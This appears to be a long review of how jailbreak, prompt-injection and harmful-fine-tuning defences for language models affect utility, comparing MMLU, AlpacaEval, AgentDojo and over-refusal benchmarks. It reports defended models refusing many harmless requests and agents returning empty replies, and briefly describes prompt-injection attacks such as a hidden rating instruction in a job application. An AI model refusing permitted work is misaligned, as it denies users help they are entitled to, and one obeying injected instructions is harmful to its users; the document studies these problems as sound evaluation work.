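Each cell below gives the percentage of MMLU questions answered correctly, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

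| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-Reminder | PAT | ICD | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54 / 5 | 54 / 8 | 52 / 10 | 55 / 13 | 58 / 11 | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 18 / 7 | 18 / 10 | 16 / 22 | 18 / 10 | 11 / 12 | 50 / 42 (Safe Unlearning) |
| Vicuna 7B | 48 / 11 | 47 / 29 | 48 / 38 | 50 / 35 | 48 / 26 | 49 / 40 (Safe Unlearning) |
| Llama 2 7B | 31 / 46 | 31 / 60 | 30 / 76 | 2 / 47 | 3 / 91 | – |
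| Llama 3 8B | 66 / 19 | 65 / 36 | 64 / 76 | 58 / 58 | 64 / 75 | 62 / 95 (CST) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 / 8 | 65 / 15 | 66 / 38 | 46 / 39 | 58 / 36 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77 / 9 | 77 / 12 | 82 / 22 | 80 / 6 | 82 / 13 | – |

The table omits the perplexity filter because its results matched the undefended model's in every case. The filter also stopped no additional attacks, so it preserved utility only because it almost never intervened.

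Llama 2 lost the most accuracy, falling from 31% to 2% with PAT. That is a drop of 29 percentage points, or more than nine tenths of the original score, though Mai and colleagues describe it as a decrease of 29%. GPT-3.5 also lost 19 points with PAT. GPT-4 gained three to five points with the three defences that add text, possibly because its reasoning became about a third longer. With only 570 questions, though, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

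Averaged over the seven models, PAT lowered accuracy by seven points and ICD by five, while Self-Reminder and SmoothLLM lowered it by less than one. Refusals of harmless prompts rose much more, from an average of 15% without a defence to 24% with SmoothLLM, 30% with PAT, 38% with ICD and 40% with Self-Reminder. A utility table with only the MMLU column would therefore show almost no loss from Self-Reminder, although it nearly tripled the refusals.

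SmoothLLM probably does more damage than these figures show, because Mai and colleagues scored replies to the altered prompts together with replies to the originals. It also added 0.83 seconds to the average reply, a delay that accuracy scores don't measure.

### Lost knowledge or lost format

A model could score low on these questions because it has lost the relevant knowledge or because it no longer answers in the required format. Mai and colleagues don't separate the wrong answers by cause, but their results support a fairly firm conclusion.

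Screening, rewriting and padding don't change the model's weights, so they cannot erase any knowledge, and removing the added text restores the original model. Llama 2's score of 2% with PAT is also evidence that the model didn't simply lose knowledge. A model that had forgotten everything but still named an option in the required format would get about 25% by guessing. Llama 2 must therefore have failed to give a readable answer to most of the questions.

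Mai and colleagues found part of the cause for ICD by reading Llama 2's replies to the harmless prompts. The model was refusing the dangerous question in the defence's example and ignoring the user's question. The same confusion probably explains why Llama 2 scored 3% on MMLU with ICD. It is less likely to explain the result with PAT, which hardly changed how often Llama 2 refused harmless prompts. It is more plausible that the model failed to follow the answer format there.

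The format can greatly change a model's score even without a defence. Mistral v0.2 scored 18% on the rewritten questions, which is worse than guessing, while *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, discussed below, reports 59.1% for the same model on ordinary MMLU. Llama 3 scores about 66% on either version. Safe Unlearning raised Mistral's score from 18% to 50%, and Mai and colleagues traced the improvement to better formatting, not greater knowledge.

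Only the three fine-tuned models could have lost knowledge. Vicuna's score rose by one point, and Mistral's formatting improved, which hides any loss of knowledge. Llama 3 lost four points after CST, but it also refused 95% of the harmless prompts, so some of those points may be refusals as well. The study provides good evidence that defences make models refuse more and sometimes disrupt their instruction-following, but almost no evidence that they make models lose knowledge. A formatting failure is as bad as a wrong answer for a program that has to parse the answer, but a person can often still understand it.

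The improved formatting also affects the study's overall ranking, which uses an index that combines three scores:

index = (accuracy × share of attacks that fail × share of harmless prompts answered)^(1/3)

Safe Unlearning had the highest index score at 0.65, just above no defence (0.63), and CST had the lowest at 0.31. But the index averages results from two models for Safe Unlearning, one for CST and seven for the other defences. One of Safe Unlearning's two models was Mistral v0.2, whose 32-point gain in accuracy offsets a 35-point rise in refusals.

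### Tests made of harmless requests that look harmful

Several public tests measure over-refusal directly. People wrote the XSTest prompts by hand. For *OR-Bench* (2024), a language model rewrote toxic prompts into harmless ones, producing several versions of each at a time because the rewrites varied in toxicity. On the full set of about 80,000 prompts, Llama-2-7B refused 16.5% and Llama-3-8B refused 6.8%. PHTest, the source of the 500 prompts in USEBench, is another such test. These tests contain only borderline requests, so their scores don't estimate how often a deployed product refuses its users.

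Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, investigated why defences block such requests. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from ordinary prompts using a model's internal activations. The classifiers did this well but labelled harmless OR-Bench prompts as harmful. If a model's activations are similar for borderline and harmful requests, training it to refuse the harmful ones will tend to make it refuse the borderline ones too. One existing defence in their comparison cut the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B to 5.5% but made the model refuse 76% of harmless borderline prompts.

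MMLU questions mostly lie far from that boundary. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defence that acts only when a detector finds a suspicious prompt. The detector never fired on MMLU or TruthfulQA, and the paper concludes that "capability is unchanged by construction". That is correct for those two tests, but it doesn't cover requests that set off the detector. The paper's separate test of harmless prompts was more informative. The detector at first fired on 78% of harmless requests wrapped in text typical of a jailbreak, and on none after the researchers added difficult harmless examples.

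*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on both kinds of question. Its main model was LLaDA-8B, which fills in a whole masked reply step by step instead of writing from left to right.

| Defence on LLaDA-8B | Refusals on science, mathematics and programming tests | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 0.9% | 20.6% |
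| RPO (adds an optimised string, like PAT) | 0.2% | 28.3% |
| ReFuse (their own detector) | 0.7% | 15.6% |

RPO refused fewer ordinary test questions than Self-Reminder but more of the borderline ones, so anyone concerned about over-refusal would rank the two in the wrong order if they used only the first column.

Over-refusal tests need careful scoring. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares two ways of marking XSTest replies, a search for typical refusal phrases and a classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe. The classifier usually understated over-refusal, because a needless refusal is still safe text. Different procedures can also give very different rates. Two studies discussed below tested the undefended Mistral v0.2 on XSTest, and one found that it refused 10% of the prompts, the other 46%. A rise within one study is therefore more informative than a difference between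 studies.

### Circuit breakers

The best-known example of a defence with almost unchanged benchmark scores is from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Circuit breaking extends RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, from dangerous knowledge to harmful replies in general. Let a be the original model's activations on a harmful text and a′ the trained model's activations on the same text. Training reduces

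max(0, cos(a, a′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. It starts at 1, when the activations are identical, and reaches 0 when they are at right angles. As in RMU, a second loss protects the activations on a retain set. If the training works as intended, a harmless request produces the old activations and gets the old answer, while a harmful reply breaks down into a refusal or gibberish partway through.

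| Test | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral 7B v0.2 | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.6% | 65.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.5% | 42.9% | 44.1% |
| HellaSwag | 78.6% | 76.8% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Average of six benchmarks | 68.8% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Refusals on WildChat | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

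The paper reports a loss of less than 1%, which is consistent with the averages and the MT-Bench scores. Scores on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, fell by about two points for both models, but the average doesn't show this drop because other scores rose or held steady.

The developers also checked for over-refusal, which many papers of the time did not. They used 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. To count refusals, they searched for typical refusal phrases and also measured perplexity, since a model with circuit breakers may produce gibberish instead of a typical refusal. Llama-3's refusal rate nearly tripled with circuit breakers but stayed well below the 20.6% measured for Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model. The developers could not have used XSTest as an independent check, because its prompts were in the retain set.

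*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post published within days of the models' release, reports a worse result on harder prompts, with refusals on OR-Bench rising from 4% to 38.5%. This is compatible with the 6.2% on WildChat, because every OR-Bench prompt resembles a harmful request and most WildChat requests don't.

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained their own circuit-breaker models, adding examples of attacks that take place over several messages. They also tried gradient ascent on harmful replies.

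| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3% | 79.1% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| with circuit breakers | 67.7% | 78.5% | 23.6% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 60.0% | 45.3% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| with circuit breakers | 59.9% | 46.6% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 80.7% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
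| with circuit breakers | 74.2% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 34.0% | 43.7% |
| with gradient ascent | 74.6% | 80.4% | 58.4% | 67.7% | 85.3% |

After gradient ascent, Qwen refused 85% of the harmless PHTest prompts, yet its MMLU score rose slightly. Its GSM8K score didn't reflect the change either, even though GSM8K requires a written answer.

The added attack examples account for much of the rise in refusals with circuit breakers. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen without them, it refused 6.7% of OR-Bench prompts, compared with 34% with them. The 38.5% in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* came from a model trained without Lu and colleagues' data, so the original method can also cause severe over-refusal, at least on some models. Qwen scored 74.2% on MMLU with or without the added examples, so a developer who checked only that score would have had no reason to prefer either version.

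Lu and colleagues' own method, X-Boundary, trains the model to keep its activations on borderline harmless requests away from those on harmful ones. It brought Llama-3's refusals on OR-Bench back to 8.0%, the original rate. However, Lu and colleagues also took the borderline training prompts from the OR-Bench collection, after filtering out overlaps with the test. On PHTest, refusals were still 28.7%, twice the original rate, so the OR-Bench result overstates a real improvement.

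### Defences that change other risks

Over-refusal is one of many behaviours that can change while MMLU scores barely change. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) applied six methods to each of three small models, producing 18 defended models. Two methods target harmful content, two social bias and two leaks of private information. The largest drop in MMLU score among the 18 was 2.36 percentage points. They used MMLU only to check that they had not broken the models, and they caution that it is not a full measure of usefulness.

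They then measured the risks that each method was not meant to change. After setting aside comparisons with very low starting values, they had 97, of which 42 showed a significant increase in risk and 37 a significant decrease. These are some of the larger changes:

| Model and method | Method's target | MMLU | Other behaviour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Safe Unlearning | Harmful content | 55.0% → 54.9% | Fails to refuse requests for private information | 2.4% → 31.2% |
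| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Privacy | 48.0% → 46.5% | Fails to refuse harmful instructions | 37.1% → 50.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Task Vector | Bias | 55.0% → 52.6% | Fails to refuse harmful instructions | 19.0% → 29.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | Harmful content | 48.0% → 47.6% | Agrees with stereotypes | 75.0% → 29.1% |

The last row shows a decrease in risk. The six models defended against harmful content had 17 such decreases and 9 increases. The methods aimed at bias did worst, with 22 increases and 8 decreases.

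Meng and colleagues trained each defended model once and ran it five times on the same prompts with different random seeds. A significant result therefore means that a change exceeds the randomness in the model's replies, but it might not recur if they trained the model again. To test whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, they selected four of the cases where a risk had risen and fine-tuned the original models on GSM8K instead, with a similar amount of training. The risk fell in two cases and rose by less than half as much in the other two, so the defences seem responsible for most of the increase in these four cases.

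MMLU cannot detect such changes because its questions never call for the behaviour concerned. One of the privacy tests gives the model the words "the email address of", a person's name and "is", and checks whether it completes the sentence with a real address from its training data. Two models could give the same answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions and still differ completely on that test. Averaging over 57 subjects hid the lost virology knowledge, but it does not explain why MMLU misses these changes, and a longer or harder exam of the same type would miss them too.

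A privacy test can also miss the change if it uses only direct requests. Meng and colleagues examined 14 defended models that other developers had published, including a version of Mistral v0.2 with Safe Unlearning, the combination that gained 32 points in USEBench. Like the original model, this version refused every direct request for private information. But when the researchers used unfinished sentences to extract email addresses, they succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 34% for the original model.

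## Prompt-injection defences, tested by comparison with a weak model

A prompt injection can be as simple as a line hidden in a job application that tells the model to rate the candidate ten out of ten. The model may follow that line instead of the user's request.

In a prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong, unlike in a jailbreak or when someone asks an agent to do harm. A good defence therefore lets the model complete the user's task as if the hidden instruction weren't there. Two early defences, StruQ and SecAlign, appeared to do this with almost no loss of utility. But both papers measured utility mainly by comparing replies with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

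### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent prompt injection by separating the trusted instruction from outside text, called the data. A program puts each in its own marked part of the input and deletes any copies of the markers from the data, so that an attacker cannot fake them. The paper compares prompt injection to an old telephone fraud, in which callers made free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the handset. The fraud worked because the network sent its control signals over the same line as the voice, and engineers fixed it by separating the two.

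To teach the model what the markers mean, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on Cleaned Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged to preserve utility. In the other half, they added an unrelated instruction to the data part of each example that had one, and kept the answer to the original instruction as the correct one.

SecAlign also shows the model the wrong answer. In an example from Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes the task of checking whether a number is prime. The injected text asks whether dinosaurs exist. The good reply is the code, and the bad reply is that dinosaurs are extinct. Training uses DPO, the preference method that also appears among the unlearning methods, and reduces

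−log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the current model gives a reply, p₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

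A "good" reply in this sense only has to answer the right instruction. If the reply is short or clumsy, the model learns to write that way. This matters because text-davinci-003, the reference model in the utility test, also wrote the Cleaned Alpaca answers used for training.

### How two unequal models get the same win rate

Both papers reported AlpacaEval win rates, the share of prompts on which the judge, a version of GPT-4, preferred the tested model's reply. StruQ changed one model's win rate from 67.2% to 67.6% and another's from 80.0% to 78.7%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. SecAlign changed the win rates of the five models in its paper by amounts ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.2. The paper concluded that its models had "similar utility" to the originals.

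Comparison with a weak model can hide a loss of quality. Suppose, for example, that every reply has a true quality mark out of ten and the reference model always earns 4. The original model earns 9 on 80 of 100 prompts and 3 on the other 20. The defended model earns 5 on the same 80 prompts and still earns 3 on the rest. Both models beat the reference on 80 prompts, so both have a win rate of 80%. If the judge compared the original and defended models directly, the original would win on 80 prompts and tie on 20. With ties split evenly, the defended model's win rate would be 10%.

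Comparison with a weak model can still detect severe damage. When Chen and colleagues applied their own version of a competing defence, BIPIA, to a Vicuna model, the model's win rate fell from 62.9% to 32.3%. But if a model is much better than the reference, its answers can get a lot worse before it starts losing comparisons.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, made this objection and proposed two changes. The first is to compare the defended model directly with the original model. The second is to measure absolute utility as well:

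absolute utility = (1/n) × Σ U(model's answer, correct answer)

The sum runs over n tasks. For a multiple-choice question, U is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For summaries and grammar corrections, U measures how closely the answer's wording matches a correct text.

Jia and colleagues tested the models that the StruQ and SecAlign teams had released. One test set contained 700 items from seven language tasks, including spam detection, sentiment classification and summarisation. The other contained 200 MMLU questions. The win rates against text-davinci-003 below come from the SecAlign paper, and the other results come from Jia and colleagues.

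| Model | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Win rate against undefended version | Seven language tasks | 200 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 85.4% | – | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| with StruQ | 80.8% | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| with SecAlign | 85.9% | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B base, trained on the same data without injections | 69.5% | – | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| with StruQ | 68.8% | 48.0% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
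| with SecAlign | 68.9% | 55.0% | 0.54 | 0.37 |

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, the conclusion depends on the reference model. The SecAlign version scored slightly better than the original when each was compared with text-davinci-003, but it lost almost two thirds of direct comparisons with the original. Its scores also fell by 17 points on the language tasks and 11 on MMLU. Jia and colleagues also found that both defences stopped fewer attacks than the original papers had reported.

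The SecAlign paper contained a hint of the problem. Chen and colleagues also asked the judge to compare defended models directly with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using another set of prompts called SEP. StruQ had a win rate of 18.9%, close to the 21.6% that Jia and colleagues later found. SecAlign did much better on SEP, at 46.6%, so the size of its loss depends on the prompts.

The MMLU result needs some care. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 45% on the 200 questions, though it gets about 66% in most other studies. The SecAlign paper also ran ordinary MMLU and found losses of only two to three points on two other models. Jia and colleagues scored the model's written response, so part of their larger drop may come from the model failing to answer in the expected format rather than from lost knowledge, as with the jailbreak defences.

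### Loss from the defence and loss from the data

The lower half of the table helps separate two possible causes. StruQ and SecAlign both used Llama-3-8B, a base model, meaning one that has had no post-training. They trained one copy on Cleaned Alpaca in the ordinary way, and trained the defended copies on the same data with injections added. Any difference between the ordinary copy and the defended ones should therefore come from the defence.

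That difference is small. The defended copies scored four points lower on the language tasks and three to five points lower on MMLU, where five points amount to ten questions. SecAlign even won 55% of the direct comparisons. Jia and colleagues say these results indicate "some degree of utility loss". That is fair for the language tasks, but the MMLU result rests on few questions.

The comparison for the Instruct model is different because the undefended version never trained on Cleaned Alpaca. Meta had already given it much better post-training. After SecAlign, this stronger model scored lower than the defended base model on both tests, 0.48 against 0.54 and 0.34 against 0.37. The most likely explanation is that training it to imitate an older model's answers undid some of Meta's work. Measuring how much would require a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on Cleaned Alpaca without any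 injections, which Jia and colleagues didn't have. Their study therefore shows that the released Instruct models are worse, but not that learning to ignore injected instructions must make a model this much worse.

Comparing a defended model with one given the same training on clean data is the right way to study the defence itself. For a developer who already has a good chat model, though, the relevant comparison is with that model.

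Jia and colleagues are less strict about a third defence, Instruction Hierarchy, which OpenAI used to train GPT-4o mini to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. They conclude that the defence maintains utility from GPT-4o mini's scores of 0.71 on the language tasks and 0.73 on MMLU. Those scores are decent, but without scores for the same model before the defence, it is impossible to tell whether the model became less useful.

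### The reply from SecAlign's developers

Sizhe Chen, who led both original papers, later confirmed that SecAlign can badly damage a model. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025; current version 2026) applied SecAlign to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and used eight utility tests. Two of these test agents. AgentDojo has 97 tasks that need tools, such as reading a landlord's notice and adjusting a rent payment, and WASP has 37 tasks on websites, such as opening an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The paper also introduced an improved method, itself called Meta-SecAlign.

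| Test without attacks | Items | Original | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 86.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 805 | 44.2% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| AgentDojo | 97 | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP | 37 | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |

With SecAlign, the model lost half a point on MMLU, but the number of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 58 to 6. A reader who saw only the MMLU score would have concluded that the model was still useful, when it had lost most of its ability to work as an agent. Agents are also the systems most exposed to prompt injection. AlpacaEval, with a stronger reference model, showed a loss of 5.5 points, which is far smaller than the loss on AgentDojo. The WASP result is less certain because the drop was only from 23 tasks to 17.

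Chen and colleagues traced much of the collapse to the position of the injected text. SecAlign always adds it at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction comes last. In AgentDojo, the user's request follows several instructions in the developer's message, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty reply. The AlpacaEval runs had no developer's message, so this shortcut was less likely to do harm there. The SecAlign paper had acknowledged that its utility tests gave the model only one instruction at a time, and its developers were unsure what would happen with several.

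Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data, and it takes the good and bad replies from the original model instead of Cleaned Alpaca. Chen and colleagues also tried the changes separately:

| Training replies written by | Position of injections | MMLU | AlpacaEval | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (SecAlign) | End | 85.8% | 38.7% | 6.2% |
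| The model itself | End | 82.1% | 43.2% | 15.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | Beginning or end | 85.9% | 40.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | Beginning or end | 85.8% | 45.5% | 57.7% |
| The model itself (Meta-SecAlign) | Beginning or end | 85.9% | 44.7% | 84.5% |

Fixing only the replies or only the position raised the AgentDojo score by nine points, while fixing both raised it by 78. Either flaw in the data was therefore enough to ruin the model on agent tasks, so it makes little sense to assign each a fixed share of the loss. MMLU is a poor guide to which version to use, because the three versions with varied positions score within a tenth of a point of each other on it but range from 15.5% to 84.5% on AgentDojo. Using GPT-5's replies kept utility close to the original's, but the resulting model followed injected instructions more often.

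The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% on AgentDojo occurred only with this Llama model, so it doesn't show that the new defence makes agents better in general. In the logs, the original model often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept restarting the same calls, and the defended model did so less often. Chen and colleagues don't know why. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered the AgentDojo score by one or two tasks out of 97. These results are good evidence against another collapse, but 97 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points.

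The paper also shows how easily an average can hide such a collapse. Users can adjust the strength of Meta-SecAlign after training, and one chart plots average utility at different strengths. The average, which weights each test by its number of items, stays between about 74% and 75%. MMLU and SEP together have more than 23,000 items, while the two agent tests have 134, so the average would drop by less than half a point if the model failed every agent task. The paper plots the individual tests as well, and those plots are more informative.

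### Detectors that rank well and still raise false alarms

Other defences leave the model unchanged and screen the data with a detector, which blocks any text that scores above a threshold. For such a defence, the main loss of utility comes from false alarms, which Jia and colleagues measure as

false positive rate = clean texts flagged / all clean texts

Some papers report only the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random text with an injection scores higher than a random clean text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose all clean texts score between 0.80 and 0.90, all injected texts score between 0.95 and 0.99, and the detector blocks any text that scores above 0.5. The AUC is 1, but the detector blocks every clean text.

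PromptGuard, a detector released by Meta, had an AUC of 0.92 on the seven language tasks and missed no attacks, but it flagged 89% of clean inputs. A summarising tool behind that detector would reject about nine in ten harmless documents. Attention Tracker, another detector, had an AUC of 1.00 on the MMLU questions and raised no false alarms, but it missed 69% of the injections.

These failures are partly due to the choice of threshold. An AUC of 0.92 means that a higher threshold would have avoided many of PromptGuard's false alarms but missed some attacks. However, a developer has to choose the threshold before seeing users' texts, and a threshold that suits one kind of text may not suit another. On the MMLU questions, PromptGuard's AUC was only 0.75, so no threshold would have worked well there.

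### Wider tests in PIArena

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on 1,700 tasks from 13 datasets, including question answering, summarisation and code completion. Some inputs were more than twenty times as long as others. The scores below are from runs without an attack. SecAlign++ is the paper's name for Meta-SecAlign, and DataSentinel is another detector.

| Task | No defence | SecAlign++ | PromptGuard | DataSentinel | Attention Tracker |
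|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a short passage (SQuAD) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Questions about retrieved web text (MS MARCO) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Finding a passage in a long text | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Code completion | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Average of 13 datasets | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The detectors' results depend strongly on the kind of text. DataSentinel caused almost no loss on short passages but blocked most of the long ones. Attention Tracker, which raised no false alarms in Jia and colleagues' study, made the system useless on web text. PromptGuard, which flagged 89% of the clean inputs in that study, lowered the average here by only eight points. A false positive rate measured on one collection of texts is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. Three defences kept the average at 0.72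 or above, so a defence can avoid a large loss.

The 16-point drop for SecAlign++ is harder to interpret. It seems to contradict the small losses in the *Meta-SecAlign* paper, but the comparison may not be fair, because Meta-SecAlign was released as fine-tuned Llama models, while the undefended scores come from Qwen3-4B. The scoring of the shorter tasks is also weak. Qwen3-4B was also the judge, and it was told to decide whether a reply completes the task without considering whether it is correct. A score of 1.00 on SQuAD therefore means only that the model always attempted an answer. The code-completion score doesn't depend on this judge, and there SecAlign++ got about a third of the undefended score. This is a reason to test the defence on code, but it doesn't prove that the defence caused the whole drop.

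The agent results have a similar flaw. SecAlign++ scored 0.19 on AgentDojo, against 0.52 for an undefended agent running on GPT-4o, so the gap includes the difference between the two models. No one outside OpenAI can apply SecAlign++ to GPT-4o's weights. These runs also appear to have included attacks, unlike those in the table above.

The comparison is sounder for defences that only edit the data, because the same GPT-4o does the tasks with and without them. PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected instructions, then removes them. It left the average on the 13 datasets unchanged at 0.74, but lowered the AgentDojo score from 0.52 to 0.38 and the score on *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer set of agent tasks, from 0.56 to 0.06. DataFilter, which also edits the data, raised the AgentDojo score to 0.68 but lowered the *AgentDyn* score to 0.25.

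Geng and colleagues describe *AgentDyn* as an extension of AgentDojo with more open-ended tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. These additions probably explain much of the drop. In real work, the data often contains instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as the installation steps in a software manual. A defence that removes or ignores every instruction in the data will fail at such tasks even when it works as designed.

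The same training can help when the user wants the model to treat an instruction as mere text. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to reword sentences that were themselves commands, it did so correctly 19.8% of the time and often carried out the command instead. Meta-SecAlign reworded them correctly 78.9% of the time. Whether the defence helps or harms therefore depends partly on what the user wants done with instructions in the data. About three quarters of AlpacaEval prompts have no data part, so they cannot test this.

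## Protection against harmful fine-tuning, tested with sentiment and school mathematics

Companies such as OpenAI and Mistral let customers fine-tune their models. The customer uploads examples of a task, and the company trains a specialised version of the model on them. If some examples show the model complying with harmful requests, whether by design or by accident, the training can stop the model from refusing such requests. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can do the same on their own computers, outside the developer's control.

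A defence has to keep the model safe during fine-tuning and still let it learn the customer's task. Papers usually check the second requirement with fine-tuning accuracy, the score on new examples of the same task. The usual tasks are SST-2, AG News (sorting news items into four topics), GSM8K and AlpacaEval. A high score means the model can learn that task, but the score doesn't measure whether the model has kept its other abilities. When other researchers tested general abilities, they found large losses in several defended models.

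### How the defences work

Some defences prepare the model before any customer trains it. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) disturbs the output of each layer while the model is learning to refuse. It picks the disturbance that most weakens the model's refusals and trains the model to refuse anyway, because the customer's data is expected to cause a similar disturbance later. Stronger disturbances lead to fewer harmful replies but also lower accuracy on the customer's task.

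*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that minimises

f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w′)]

where w stands for the model's weights, f is the loss on examples of refusals and h is the loss on examples of harmful answers. The weights w′ are those the model would have after one simulated step of harmful training. The bracket therefore measures how much an attacker would gain from one step, and λ sets how much this counts.

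*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) changes the customer's training instead. By default it alternates between 100 steps on refusals and 900 on the customer's data, with a penalty on how far the weights move in each phase. The penalty limits all learning, including on the customer's task, so some loss of accuracy would not be surprising.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, combine preparation similar to Booster's with a weight for each of the customer's examples. The weight grows with

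r = log(p(customer's answer) / p(refusal))

where p is the probability that the current model gives to each reply. A film review with the answer "positive" should get a high weight, and instructions for making a bomb a low one. A harmless example that looks dangerous, such as a toxicologist's question about a poison, might also get a low weight. Film reviews and school mathematics would not reveal that problem.

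### The reported scores

The table gives each paper's results for its own method. "Undefended" models had ordinary safety training and then ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, 5% to 20% of which was harmful. The last column is the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Test items, in column order | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Harmful replies |
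|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, undefended | 500, 500, 500, 200 | 94.8% | 89.2% | 23.4% | 43.1% | 60.4% |
| with Vaccine | same | 93.0% | 89.2% | 22.4% | 44.2% | 50.9% |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 872, 1,000, 1,000, 122 | 93.9% | 91.9% | 24.3% | 45.6% | 47.3% |
| with Lisa | same | 96.0% | 89.6% | 28.0% | 41.4% | 37.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, undefended | 872, 1,000, 1,000, 122 | 93.1% | 85.9% | 15.2% | 45.7% | 30.0% |
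| with Booster | same | 93.2% | 87.2% | 17.1% | 45.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, undefended | 872, 1,000, 1,000, 105 | 92.7% | 85.4% | 10.9% | 61.4% | 33.6% |
| with Antibody | same | 93.6% | 87.3% | 15.1% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

In these figures, the protection barely lowers the utility scores and sometimes raises them, but the four scores in each row come from four different models. The researchers trained one copy on film reviews, another on news items, and so on, and tested each copy only on its own task. The scores therefore don't show whether the film-review model could still do arithmetic.

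This is a sensible test for a customer who wants only a film-review classifier. It is much less informative for a company that will offer the same prepared model to thousands of customers, or for someone who downloads the weights and uses the model as a general assistant.

Even as a test of learning, SST-2 is easy to pass. *Lisa* includes runs on Llama-2-7B with 5,000 harmful training examples and no film reviews. The undefended model then scored 20.9% on SST-2, and the model with Vaccine classified only one of 872 reviews correctly. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models must usually have written something other than "positive" or "negative". With 500 film reviews in the training data, the scores were 89.7% and 82.1%. Those reviews more likely taught the models to reply with one of the two words than to recognise praise.

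### Why sentiment scores cannot rank the defences

Two of the papers each compared five methods on Llama-2-7B. *Booster* (2024) compared undefended training, Lisa, Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise, which pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the same methods, but with Antibody in place of RepNoise. The table gives the lowest and highest score among the five methods in each comparison.

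| Comparison | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Harmful replies after SST-2 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 92.3–93.7% | 83.2–87.2% | 12.0–17.1% | 41.4–45.7% | 8.3–33.7% |
| 2026 | 91.7–93.6% | 82.4–87.3% | 9.2–16.3% | 54.3–65.2% | 1.5–44.2% |

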